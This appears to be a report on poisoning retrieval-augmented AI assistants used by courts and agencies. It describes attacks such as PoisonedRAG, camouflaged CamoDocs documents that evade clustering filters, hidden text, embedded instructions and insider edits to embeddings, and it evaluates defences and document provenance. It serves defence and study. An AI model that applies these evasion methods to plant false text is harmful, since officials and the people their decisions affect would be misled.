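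Some researchers also dispute the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, a 2026 editorial with 66 signatories, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the journal found no scientific error and should reverse its decision. Van den Berg has refused to do so. One signatory, Helmut Greim, is the lead author of another glyphosate paper that a different publisher is investigating over ghostwriting claims, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). A co-author of that paper stands by its integrity.

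The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. Scientists still dispute this, according to PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026). The deception was about who was speaking, as it was with the fake think tank that an advertising firm set up for the Israeli government. A fact-checker who checked each sentence against the studies might have found nothing wrong.

The Irish and glyphosate cases show a similar pattern. The clearest signs of influence were in busy trial courts and in guidance and reference documents. Appeal courts showed no measurable effect, and the best-documented formal assessment had better evidence to rely on.

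### How often people check

Nobody seems to have measured how often officials open the sources behind an AI answer. The closest figure is for the general public, from a Pew Research Center study that tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Professionals preparing a decision presumably check sources more often than that.

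The many court decisions about invented citations show that some lawyers skip even the easiest check, whether a cited case exists. Those lawyers are unlikely to investigate who wrote a real document and why. But the decisions don't show how often lawyers skip this check, because they leave out filings by lawyers who checked every citation and fakes that nobody noticed.

People who do their own searching seem to handle false pages well. In Shah and Ozgur's artificial web, a false article reduced the accuracy of a small group of people far less than it reduced GPT-5's. This suggests that people are most vulnerable when they accept a model's answer without searching, and models seldom include a warning that would prompt them to search.

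### Where the safeguards are missing

Poisoning is a concern because an attacker can cheaply plant text that reaches many officials and leaves no obvious sign of error in the model's answer. It may still not change an important decision, because many people are involved in making one. Such safeguards are strong in some kinds of government work and almost absent in others.

An opposing party is probably the best check, since it has a reason and a right to look for mistakes. But many litigants have no lawyer, and some, like the employer in the Parauapebas case, never respond. Uncontested applications have no opposing party.

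Staff review depends on having enough people with the time and expertise to check. The Irish High Court has one assistant for every 76 judgments, who can't trace every statement to its source, and a judge who researches a question during a hearing has only minutes. A large agency may have specialists who would notice a wrong noise limit at once, but a small local authority may have one planner who relies on the AI assistant because there is no specialist to ask.

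Notice and comment lets outsiders correct an agency's proposed rule before it takes effect, but it also lets attackers submit text. US agencies can generally issue guidance without it. EFSA's assessment of glyphosate included a public consultation, several rounds of comment from national experts and meetings on disputed points. A guideline for local health officers is unlikely to get comparable review, yet it may be the document an assistant retrieves.

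Appeals correct errors of law better than errors of fact. If a trial court got a noise limit wrong, an appeal court would look up the regulation and see that the limit is 40 decibels. But appeal courts usually accept the facts as the trial court found them, so if the trial judge believed an invented survey of residents, the error could go uncorrected. Most decisions never reach an appeal court.

Better sources are the only safeguard that works before the official sees the answer, but there may be no better sources on a local dispute or a little-known company.

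An attacker who wants to change a single contested decision would probably do better to spend the money on a good lawyer than on poisoning. Poisoning is a more serious threat to routine work that nobody outside the office sees.

Early legislative research is the clearest example. An aide's briefing note is usually private, so opponents don't read it, agencies don't invite comments on it and nobody can appeal against it. If the note misstated the current noise limit as 50 decibels, the lawyers who draft the bill would probably catch the mistake. But if a slanted summary of the health research persuaded the legislator not to propose a bill, those lawyers would have nothing to draft and so would not catch the slant.

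## Filtering retrieved text and limiting what one document can do

When no opponent or appeal court will check an answer, software has to catch planted text before an official relies on it. It can do this when staff load a document, between retrieval and generation, or while the model generates its answer.

### Removing hidden text on intake

Hidden text is the easiest kind to remove, because software can detect it without determining whether it is true. One method checks the colour, size and position of each character and discards white-on-white text, tiny letters and anything outside the page. It misses text hidden in ways its rules don't cover, such as underneath a picture. A more general method converts each page to an image, runs character recognition on it and compares the result with the text in the file. Words that appear only in the file are probably hidden.

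Comparing a file's text with the visible page produces some false alarms. Character recognition misreads small print and tables, and some files contain invisible text for good reasons, such as image descriptions for blind readers. A court has to keep the original file as evidence, but it could give the model only the words that match the visible page and send the differences to staff. For scanned filings, it could build a new text layer instead of trusting the filer's.

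Xu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have built a toolkit, PhantomText, that hides text where document-loading software will read it. But removing hidden text does not address false statements in visible text.

### Blocking editable websites

A research agent has no intake stage, but its operator can block whole websites. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech blocked eight sites that host user-generated content and reran their 176 questions through Co-STORM.

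| Average per question | No blocking | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report | 547 words | 514 words |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent did not search more to replace the missing pages. The paper's abstract says blocking degrades the reports, but their score fell by only 0.04 points. The researchers argue that the score, which another language model assigned, mostly reflects how well the agent writes and may not capture the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, but it means the actual harm to the reports is unknown.

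A legislature that blocks Reddit would probably lose little when researching the current noise limit, but it might lose the best evidence available on why people give up on applying for a benefit. Blocking also misses editable sites that aren't on the blocklist and official sites that criminals have hacked.

### Looking for passages that stand out

Some early attacks used strings of near-gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a text:

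PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁))

Here N is the number of text fragments, and p is the probability the model gave to each fragment, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 options for each fragment.

Filtering out the least fluent text fails against well-written falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 Reddit-style snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. Poisoned snippets scored as more fluent than ordinary ones 67.5% of the time on the best of three measures, compared with 50% by chance. Such a filter would therefore tend to delete real comments and keep the planted ones. In an agency's document store, it might delete letters from residents who write badly.

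Fluent but false documents can also make a model's answers much less accurate. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, had one model write both true reference articles and false versions of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 98.6% of exam questions correctly with the true articles, 42.3% with no documents, and 27% with the false articles.

Dropping passages that repeat the user's question works much better against simple attacks. In *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), this filter cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and an attack using embedded instructions to below 12%, and it lowered accuracy without an attack by at most 3.3 percentage points. But official FAQ pages also repeat the user's question, often word for word, so an agency would need to exempt its own pages.

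Attackers can get around this check by rewording the question. In tests reported in *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), an average of 4.97 out of five planted texts still ranked in the top 50 after rewording.

Other filters use attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. A planted passage that determines the answer may receive far more weight than the others, so these filters drop passages with unusually high weight. But a regulation that settles the question should also receive a lot of weight, so the filters could drop it too.

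An operator can also have a second language model judge every passage. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would add 7% to 11% to an agent's model calls if it covered only user-generated content, and 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how many planted texts it would catch or how false alarms would affect the reports. Jung and colleagues tested such a filter, a 20-billion-parameter safety model. In their main test with a small Llama model, embedded instructions still succeeded 31% of the time and PoisonedRAG's false statements 60%. A likely reason for the difference is that a command is easier to spot in a reference document than a wrong number.

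### Clustering

An attacker who creates five texts for one question usually produces similar ones, especially if the same model writes them all. Their embeddings then lie close together, and a filter can detect the cluster. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies such a filter to the whole document store before retrieval, removing documents that are too close to the centre of their cluster. In a government store, this could also remove form letters and standard permit conditions, which are legitimate but nearly identical.

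*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the best-known clustering defence, examines only the passages the retriever has picked. Its first stage sorts them into two clusters and removes a suspiciously tight one, after checking how many words its passages share to avoid discarding genuine passages along with a single planted one. In the second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

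The second stage provides most of the protection when there is only one planted text, because one text can't form the cluster that the first stage looks for. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, attacks using a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 43% to 68% of questions without a defence, 40% to 54% with the first stage alone, and 11% to 13% with both stages. The defence did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. But the questions were about general knowledge, which the model had often learned in training.

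TRIS, a 2026 method, puts three filters between the retriever and the model:

1. It computes new embeddings for the 50 retrieved passages with a different program, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. It drops passages whose opening words closely match the question.
3. It asks a model to answer from memory and drops passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update. By default, this filter runs only when the first two disagree.

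| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with TRIS | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% |

The simplest filter, which checks for a repeated question, accounts for most of the improvement. On Natural Questions, it cut attack success to 4% on its own, while clustering alone left it at 33%. When the attacker reworded the question, attack success was 32% with the first two filters combined. Running the memory check on every question reduced that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

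Clustering also discarded a lot of genuine material. In the rewording test on Natural Questions, it removed about 17 of the 50 passages, of which only two or three were planted, so about a third of the genuine passages never reached the model. When only five passages were retrieved, attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time despite the clustering. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the small number of passages to sort. Another likely reason is that five planted texts can fill all five places, leaving no genuine passages to keep.

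The researchers withdrew any claim that TRIS blocks attacks better than RobustRAG or TrustRAG after they tuned RobustRAG fairly and switched on TrustRAG's memory check. TRIS's remaining advantage is speed against attackers who copy the question. All the main results used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023.

### How camouflaged documents respond

CamoDocs, published in August 2026, is an attack designed to defeat these filters. Each of its documents joins harmless text on the subject to false text, without repeating the question. The attack also swaps some of the harmless words so that the documents' embeddings spread out instead of clustering. Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question, and the retriever passed on five passages. The table gives attack success rates on HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

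| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping passages that repeat the question | 8% | 75% |
| Removing the two most unusual passages | 62% | 76% |
| A language model as filter | 60% | 71% |
| Reranker | 62% | 62% |
| Majority vote among passages | 55% | 59% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 29% |

TrustRAG was the strongest defence, but camouflage more than tripled the attack's success against it. The camouflaged attack was much weaker on the other two collections, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. It succeeded against TrustRAG 9% of the time on the first and 16% on the second, both only about three percentage points more than PoisonedRAG. Averaged over all seven defences, it succeeded less often than PoisonedRAG on both collections.

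The documents also read badly. In the published examples, stray product and place names interrupt the sentences, so an official who opened one would know at once that something was wrong. A stricter fluency filter might catch them too, because the researchers set their filter's limit at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage. That works out to about 20,000, while the camouflaged documents averaged about 400.

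Planting more camouflaged documents made them easier to detect. With 10 per question, the attack beat TrustRAG 29% of the time, but with 25 it did so only 19% of the time. The share of retrieved planted documents that survived the filter fell from 70% to 48%. Jung and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain this. If x is the embedding of a planted document, q that of the question and c the average of all the planted embeddings, then

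mean |x − q|² = mean |x − c|² + |c − q|²

The left side measures how far the planted documents are from the question, and must be small for the retriever to pick them. The first term on the right measures how spread out they are, and must be large to keep them from forming a cluster. The last term can't be negative, so the spread can't exceed the distance from the question. Adding more documents to the same limited space probably makes the group denser.

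The most worrying result for government is that a filter can remove most of the genuine documents even when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues ran TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages, all of them genuine, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% the model scored without any documents. On HotpotQA, where the model already knew many answers, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the passages and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Changing the filter's settings never raised accuracy on NeoQA above 13%.

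Like the invented news, a regulation published last week is not in the model's training data. The loss may be smaller with a better model than the small Llama used here. NeoQA's articles also cover only a few invented storylines, so they probably resemble one another more than most documents do.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, described by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limits how much any one passage can affect the answer, without trying to identify planted text. It has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

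Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for a question about the wind turbine limit. Six genuine passages give 40 decibels, two genuine ones don't mention the limit, and two planted ones give 50. In a multiple-choice test, RobustRAG takes a simple vote, and 40 wins six to two.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "40 dB" and "the limit is forty decibels" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that occur in at least μ answers:

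μ = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer, which is 8 in the example because two passages produced "I don't know". The operator chooses α and β. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone.

| Answer | Passages | Simple vote | Default for short answers (μ = 1.6) | Default for long answers (μ = 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 decibels | 6 | Wins | Kept | Kept |
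| 50 decibels | 2 | Loses | Kept | Dropped |

At the short-answer setting, both figures remain. The model receives the keywords in alphabetical order, without their counts, so its input doesn't show that one figure had three times as much support. The stricter setting removes the false figure, but it would also remove a correct figure that appeared in only three passages.

The method's main attraction is a mathematical guarantee. In a simple vote, the answer cannot change if the winner's lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of poisoned ones. Here the lead is six and two passages are poisoned, so 40 wins whatever they contain, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. If three of the eight genuine passages had given an out-of-date limit of 50 and the other five had given 40, the lead would be only two, so the two poisoned passages could force a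 tie and the guarantee would not apply.

With one poisoned passage in ten, the defence by Xiang and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Real attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows for, succeeding at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% on short-answer questions without the defence. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most seven points on these questions, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. With five poisoned passages in ten, the defence could not guarantee any correct answers.

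RobustRAG's guarantee is a statistic about a set of test questions. Calculating it requires the correct answers and passages known to be clean, so an official can't get a guarantee for a live answer. The guarantee also assumes that the useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones. In Jung and colleagues' test, the CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG attacks broke that assumption by planting ten texts for five retrieval places, which is why RobustRAG did so badly.

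Another difficulty is that the answer to a legal question often depends on several passages. One section of a regulation may set a limit of 40 decibels at "noise-sensitive receptors", another may define that term, and a third may exempt temporary turbines. A model given only one of these can't apply the rule. Xiang and colleagues limited their tests to questions that can be answered from one passage, and suggested splitting harder ones into simpler parts.

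### Instructions and finished reports

Newer models can also resist planted text without a filter, but they seem to resist commands better than false statements. Jung and colleagues tested two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. With only a reranker in place, a document containing an instruction succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini but only 14% against Claude Haiku 4.5. PoisonedRAG's false statements succeeded 61% and 63% of the time, respectively. The false statements had a slight advantage because that attack planted ten texts per question, while the instruction attack planted only one.

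These are the smaller, cheaper models in their companies' ranges, so the strongest models may do better. But the gap between the two means an agency can't assume a new model will ignore commands in a filing just because another does.

Poisoning is hard to detect from the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic, which suggests that a search for unusual reports would not find the poisoned ones. Different questions naturally produce different reports, so a fairer baseline would have been two clean reports on the same question. The conclusion is probably still right, because the attack usually changes only a sentence or two. Blocking websites was the only defence the researchers tested for its effect on report quality.

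### One new regulation against nine old commentaries

Several of these defences treat agreement between documents as a sign that a claim is true. That is reasonable for a fact such as the height of a mountain, but law can change overnight while the old commentary stays online, so most documents may agree on a rule that no longer applies.

Suppose a new regulation has lowered the limit for wind turbines from 50 decibels to 40. The retriever passes on the regulation and nine older commentaries that were accurate when written. None of these documents is poisoned, but a simple vote still gives 50 by nine to one. In RobustRAG's short-answer version, with n = 10 and μ = 2, the system drops "40 decibels" because it occurs only once. The model then answers from keywords that don't include the current limit.

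The vote would also be very stable. If an attacker added two passages giving 40, the answer would still be 50. The same stability would keep a few true documents from correcting a wrong answer.

TrustRAG might do better by accident, if the nine commentaries are similar enough for it to remove them as a suspicious cluster. But its second stage compares the regulation with what the model learned in training, and a model trained before the change would have learned the old figure, 50. TRIS has a similar problem: its first filter could drop the regulation because its formal wording differs from that of the commentaries.

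Bin Munir and colleagues tested their memory check on ten questions about events after the model's training. The check made no judgement on any of them and wrongly removed none of the 50 genuine documents. This is reassuring for wholly new subjects, but an amended rule is different because the model has an old answer and may be confident in it.

The exception in TRIS for legitimate updates would help here if the regulation mentioned the limit it replaces. But the forged amendments in He's thesis on building regulations also mentioned the limits they supposedly replaced, so a filter can't tell a real amendment from a good forgery by the text alone.

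### Ranking by authority and date

Courts weigh legal sources by rank, date and specificity rather than by counting documents. A statute generally outranks a regulation, which outranks guidance and commentary. Between two rules of the same rank, the later one usually prevails, though a specific rule often survives a later general one.

A retrieval system could follow the same order. It would first set aside rules that were not in force on the relevant date, then answer from the highest-ranking source that addresses the question, and use lower-ranking sources only to explain that source. In the example, the system would follow the regulation over the nine commentaries, and would still do so if the retriever found more commentaries.

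The system needs a record of when each rule took effect, what it amended and which decisions affect it, because the newest document doesn't always give the rule that applies. A regulation may be published months before it takes effect, and a permit application may still fall under the limit that applied when the developer filed it. A court may also have struck the regulation down or interpreted it in a way that isn't clear from its text.

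Ranking by authority also gives up the main benefit of voting, because if one official document can outweigh nine others, so can a forged regulation. Xiang and colleagues ignored dates and search rankings because attackers can manipulate them. An attacker can write any date or official title into a document, so the system has to take both from a record that outsiders can't change. Cryptographic signing and source trust levels serve this purpose.

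The assistant could also show conflicts between sources instead of resolving them silently. It might report that the current regulation gives 40 decibels and that nine older commentaries give 50. The analyst could then open the regulation and check whether it is genuine and in force.

Neither voting nor legal rank works well for disputed evidence, such as the health research on turbine noise. No statute settles what the studies show, and if an attacker fills all five places with one-sided summaries, the vote will be unanimous but misleading. Few defences address this kind of attack on a whole subject. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack studies covered attacks on unknown future questions or broad extraction of a store's contents, but only 2 of the 56 defence studies did.

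For these questions, counting studies would work better than counting passages. The system could treat several summaries of one study as a single source, search separately for evidence on each side, and report how many studies it found for each. In the invented collection of twenty health studies, the analyst would then see that twelve found annoyance below 50 decibels, even if someone had submitted many summaries of the other eight.

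## Checking where a document came from

A system that lets one regulation outweigh nine commentaries must first confirm that the regulation is genuine. To do this, it needs provenance, which is verifiable information about who issued a document, when, and whether it has changed since. Publishers usually use hashes and digital signatures to provide this information.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. If someone changes "40 decibels" to "50 decibels" in a noise regulation, the file gives a very different code.

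A hash shows only whether two copies match. If the publisher posts the regulation and its hash on the same web page, someone who breaks into the site can replace both. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Software signs the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can make a new one without the private key. An organisation that the reader's software already trusts issues a certificate that ties the public key to the publisher's name.

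For the noise regulation, the steps would be:

1. The official publisher hashes the file and signs the hash together with its own name and the date.
2. When agency staff load the file, their software computes the hash again and checks the signature.
3. The software records the source, date and hash, and assigns a trust level, such as "law" or "letter from the public".
4. It splits the document into passages and attaches the record to each one.
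5. It recomputes the hashes of the stored files from time to time, to detect later changes.

A forged amendment raising the limit to 50 decibels would fail at step 2. A letter that gives the limit as 50 would still be accepted, but it would be classified as a letter.

A document's signature covers the whole file, so nobody can check it against the single paragraph that the retriever picks. The assistant has to rely on the record made when the file was added, and anyone who can edit that record can make the assistant treat a letter as a law.

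### What official publishers already sign

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes federal laws, the Federal Register and the documents of Congress. According to a 2020 version of its guide to digital signatures, a reader who opens a signed GPO PDF in Adobe's software sees a blue ribbon if the signature is valid and a yellow warning if the file has changed. The signature shows only that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO". GPO says its policy also requires hashes for all the content in its online system. Other federal agencies can send their PDFs to GPO for signing, according to its *Digital Content Solutions*.

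Many web browsers open a signed PDF without checking the signature, and text copied from the file doesn't carry it. The guide suggests that readers who want to add notes print the document to a new PDF. This copy keeps the eagle seal and the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information" but is no longer signed. An intake program should therefore check the signature and ignore the seal.

The main instrument for state law is the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, a 2011 model law. It requires a state that makes an electronic legal text official to preserve the text, keep it available and let readers authenticate it. Half the states have passed a version, including Oklahoma, where it became law in May 2025 according to Plural's *HB 2258* (2025).

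State versions of the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA) cover different material. The American Association of Law Libraries' table *UELMA Enactments* shows that Colorado's act includes agency rules, such as a state noise regulation, but California's covers only the constitution, statutes and codes. Seven states in the table also include court decisions.

Passing the act does not put a signed text online. As of 2025, only Ohio, Minnesota, Iowa, Hawaii, Washington, DC and the US Virgin Islands had both passed it and made their online statutes official. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since 13 of the 24 jurisdictions in the librarians' table expected no fiscal impact. California expected to spend $135,000 to $165,000 on setup and $40,000 to $70,000 a year after that, while Ohio thought a new contract might exceed $100,000 a year.

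Estonia has treated its online gazette as the authoritative source of its laws since 2002 and stopped printing the paper version in 2010. The electronic edition of the European Union's Official Journal has been the authentic one since 2013, and it carries an electronic signature.

### Official access for AI tools

An assistant can avoid many planted pages by getting the law directly from its publisher. In January 2026 GPO opened a public preview of a server that lets AI models search its GovInfo collection and fetch documents from it. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the server draws on the same data as the public website. A model that looks up a federal rule this way doesn't depend on a search engine, which might rank a Reddit comment above the rule.

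Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026), in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, announced that such servers improved the accuracy of AI data retrieval by 95%. That figure measures success at finding the right data in ordinary use, not resistance to planted text. Access to official documents also doesn't help with questions they don't answer, and a model with web search switched on may still read the Reddit comment. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* adds that GPO has no control over how well a model interprets what it retrieves.

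Not every publisher of law allows this kind of access. Liu and colleagues note that CanLII, the free Canadian database, does not let automated agents use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four major commercial AI vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none offers cryptographic provenance for the collections its models search. The vendors' tools return links to sources, but the model generates the citations. An agency that wants signature checks has to add them itself.

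### What C2PA adds

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard called Content Credentials for images, video, audio and documents. A credential is a signed record attached to a file. It contains statements about who made the file and what they did to it, along with a hash that ties the record to that exact file.

A credential's main advantage over an ordinary signature is that it can include a document's history. Suppose an environmental agency translates a noise regulation for residents. The translation can't carry the original publisher's signature, because its text is different. A credential could name the signed original as the source and the agency as the translator. C2PA (2025) also describes trusted time-stamps, which keep a credential valid after the signer's certificate has expired. This is useful for regulations, which may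 stay in force for decades.

A C2PA credential shows that the record is intact and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but C2PA states explicitly that a credential does not show whether its information is true. Even the checks on the record and signer may be unreliable, because an independent security analysis of the standard's core protocols found that the specifications do not achieve their claimed security goals.

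C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3, released in January 2026. In one method, software writes the credential into the text as invisible characters. According to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, these survive copying and pasting, unlike GPO's signatures, but the standard recommends the method only where no other will work. A filter that removes hidden text could delete the credential, so an intake program should check credentials before it cleans the text. The hash covers the whole text, so it will no longer match if someone copies only one paragraph.

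### RAGShield's trust levels

Patil proposed the most detailed design for government systems, RAGShield, in April 2026. It checks each document's signature at intake and turns its ranking of government sources into five trust levels, written τ:

- 1.0 for the Federal Register and the US Code
- 0.8 for agency publications
- 0.6 for reports by GAO and memos between agencies
- 0.3 for public comments and records released under freedom of information law
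- 0.1 for unsigned and old files

The retriever then multiplies similarity by trust:

score(q, d) = sim(η(q), η(d)) × τ(d)^α

The operator chooses α. When α is 0, trust has no effect, and higher values give it more weight. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with α set to 1 and the planted texts arriving as letters to the agency.

| Passage | Similarity | Trust level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
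| Noise regulation | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| Agency guidance | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Past decision | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| First planted letter | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Second planted letter | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Consultant's report | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The regulation now comes first, and it ranks above the best planted letter as long as α is above about 0.49. But the letters still take the last two of the five places, so the model receives both limits. To address this, RAGShield sets a minimum trust level for sensitive questions, which is 0.8 for legal and medical ones. That would leave only the first three passages in the table.

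All this depends on the regulation being signed. Patil acknowledges that most government documents are unsigned and proposes, but has not implemented, lower ceilings for them. A file verified only by its official web address could get at most 0.5. The noise regulation would then score 0.205, just below the planted letter's 0.222. It would also fall short of the minimum for legal questions, so the assistant could not use it.

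Another weakness in the design, which is easier to fix, is that the signature covers the document's hash, source and date but not its trust level. If the system stores the level instead of looking it up from the signed source each time, someone with access to the records could raise a letter's level from 0.3 to 1.0 without invalidating the signature.

### A check for contradictions

Signatures can't stop an insider who has a valid key, so RAGShield also examines the content of new documents. Its contradiction check compares a new document's embedding with those of the most authoritative documents. If the similarity is between 0.55 and 0.92, the system flags the new document as on the same subject but not a copy. Two further checks flag documents that have few close neighbours in the store or are far from the average for their topic.

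None of these checks compares what the documents claim. The contradiction check would probably flag a genuine amendment that lowers the noise limit from 50 decibels to 40, just as it would a forged one, because the amendment is on the same subject as the regulation without being a copy. A copy of the regulation with one number changed might be too similar for the check to flag.

### The test results

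Patil tested RAGShield on 500 Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, with 63 planted documents and 200 questions. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which an insider changed single numbers in 20 documents already in the store.

| Attack | Documents | No defence | Signature checks only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no signature | 15 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
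| Forged signature | 10 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 10 | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Hidden text | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 20 | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | 20 | – | – | 17.5% |

The edits succeeded because the content checks examine only new documents. The edited passages were also too similar to the originals for the contradiction check to flag, with an average similarity of 0.996. Patil recommends recording each document's hash and checking it again later. This would catch any such edit unless the insider could also change the recorded hash.

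The 0% figures are limited evidence of protection, because the attacks rarely worked even without a defence. PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five texts aimed at each question. In this test, each attack had only 8 to 20 documents for all 200 questions, so most questions probably had no document aimed at them.

The test is also weak evidence that provenance checks in particular work, because the content checks can explain the whole result. The content checks alone blocked every attack in the first five rows, without any signatures. The attacks' success rate also stayed at 0% when Patil set α to 0, which switches off the trust weighting. RAGShield raised no false alarms, but the test used encyclopedia passages. These don't include amendments to regulations, which are the genuine documents most likely to trigger a false alarm.

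The test of RAGShield simulated several parts. It replaced real signatures with codes made with a shared secret, so anyone able to check a code could also forge one. Real signature methods are well established, so this substitution matters less than the use of simplified versions of the two rival defences. Even so, the simplified RobustRAG let through at most 0.5% of attacks, hardly distinguishable from RAGShield's 0%.

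### Does it help to sign most of the store?

Patil also offers a mathematical guarantee. If a share p of the documents in the store have valid signatures, and the attacker can't forge one, then

success rate with signature checks ≤ (1 − p) × success rate without them

If an agency has signed 99% of the documents in its store and an attack would otherwise succeed 90% of the time, the formula gives a maximum success rate of 0.9%. The agency could take this as a reason to sign its archive steadily and expect the risk to fall in proportion to the unsigned share.

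An attack depends on the few passages closest to the question, not on the store as a whole, so the guarantee doesn't follow. Suppose 990,000 of the agency's million passages are signed, but the system still accepts unsigned letters and ranks by similarity alone. An attacker sends five letters about turbine noise. The letters take all five places in the search results, as they would if no passages were signed, so the attack still succeeds 90% of the time.

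The proof mixes two policies. It first assumes that the system rejects every new document without a valid signature, and then lets the attacker plant text in the unsigned part of the store. Under the first policy, an outsider can't add anything, so new attacks fail whether p is 99% or 10%. (Poison already sitting in old unsigned files is a separate problem.) Under the second policy, the success rate is

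f × r

where f is the share of targeted questions on which unsigned text can reach the model, and r is the success rate on those questions. An attacker who chooses the questions can make f equal to 1, however large p is.

An agency therefore gets its protection from the rule for new documents. But it can't refuse all unsigned documents, because it has to read letters from residents. If it signs each letter on arrival, an attacker's letter also gets a valid signature marking it as a letter. The agency would then need to keep letters out of answers about the law, either by requiring a minimum trust level or by storing letters separately.

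### Valid signatures on bad files

A system can check every signature and hash correctly and still load the wrong law. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), who both work for a company that develops software in this area, tested signed packs of documents for offline assistants. They gave a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, nine faulty updates. A signature and hash check accepted six, including an out-of-date pack, an expired one and one signed with a key the publisher had revoked.

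The out-of-date pack is especially dangerous for law. If the noise limit used to be 50 decibels, an old pack contains a genuine, correctly signed regulation with that limit. An attacker who gets the agency to reinstall the pack brings back the old limit without forging anything. When the researchers added checks on version numbers, expiry dates, revoked keys and compatibility, the device rejected all nine updates, and verification still took under five milliseconds.

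None of these checks stopped a pack with false text and a valid signature. The researchers chose 30 questions that a small model had answered correctly. After the update, the model gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

An insider can mislead the system with a pack in which every passage passes review. Packs often include precomputed embeddings because computing them on a small device is slow. A Raspberry Pi took about 29 minutes to do so for 950 passages. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) shows that a signature on the pack does not prove that the embeddings match the text. An insider can give a harmless-looking passage an embedding close to that of a chosen question, and the retriever will pick that passage.

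The obvious remedy is to recompute the embeddings and compare. But different computers give slightly different results, so the check needs some tolerance. If it accepts any embedding whose cosine with the recomputed one is at least c, the attacker can rotate an embedding by up to arccos c. The share of questions at risk is then

(1/|Q|) Σ 1[m(q) < arccos c]

where Q is the set of questions whose correct passage normally ranks first, and m(q) is the gap in degrees between that passage and its nearest rival. In the wind turbine store, the agency's guidance (cosine 0.46) leads the consultant's report (0.43) by 1.9 degrees. A tolerance of c = 0.999 sounds strict, but it allows 2.6 degrees, enough to put the report first.

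Between 98% and 100% of questions were at risk when the tolerance was set from measured differences between two versions of the same embedding program. An attack within that tolerance cut correct answers on the Raspberry Pi from 75% to 39%. An agency can avoid the problem by taking only the signed text from its supplier and computing the embeddings itself.

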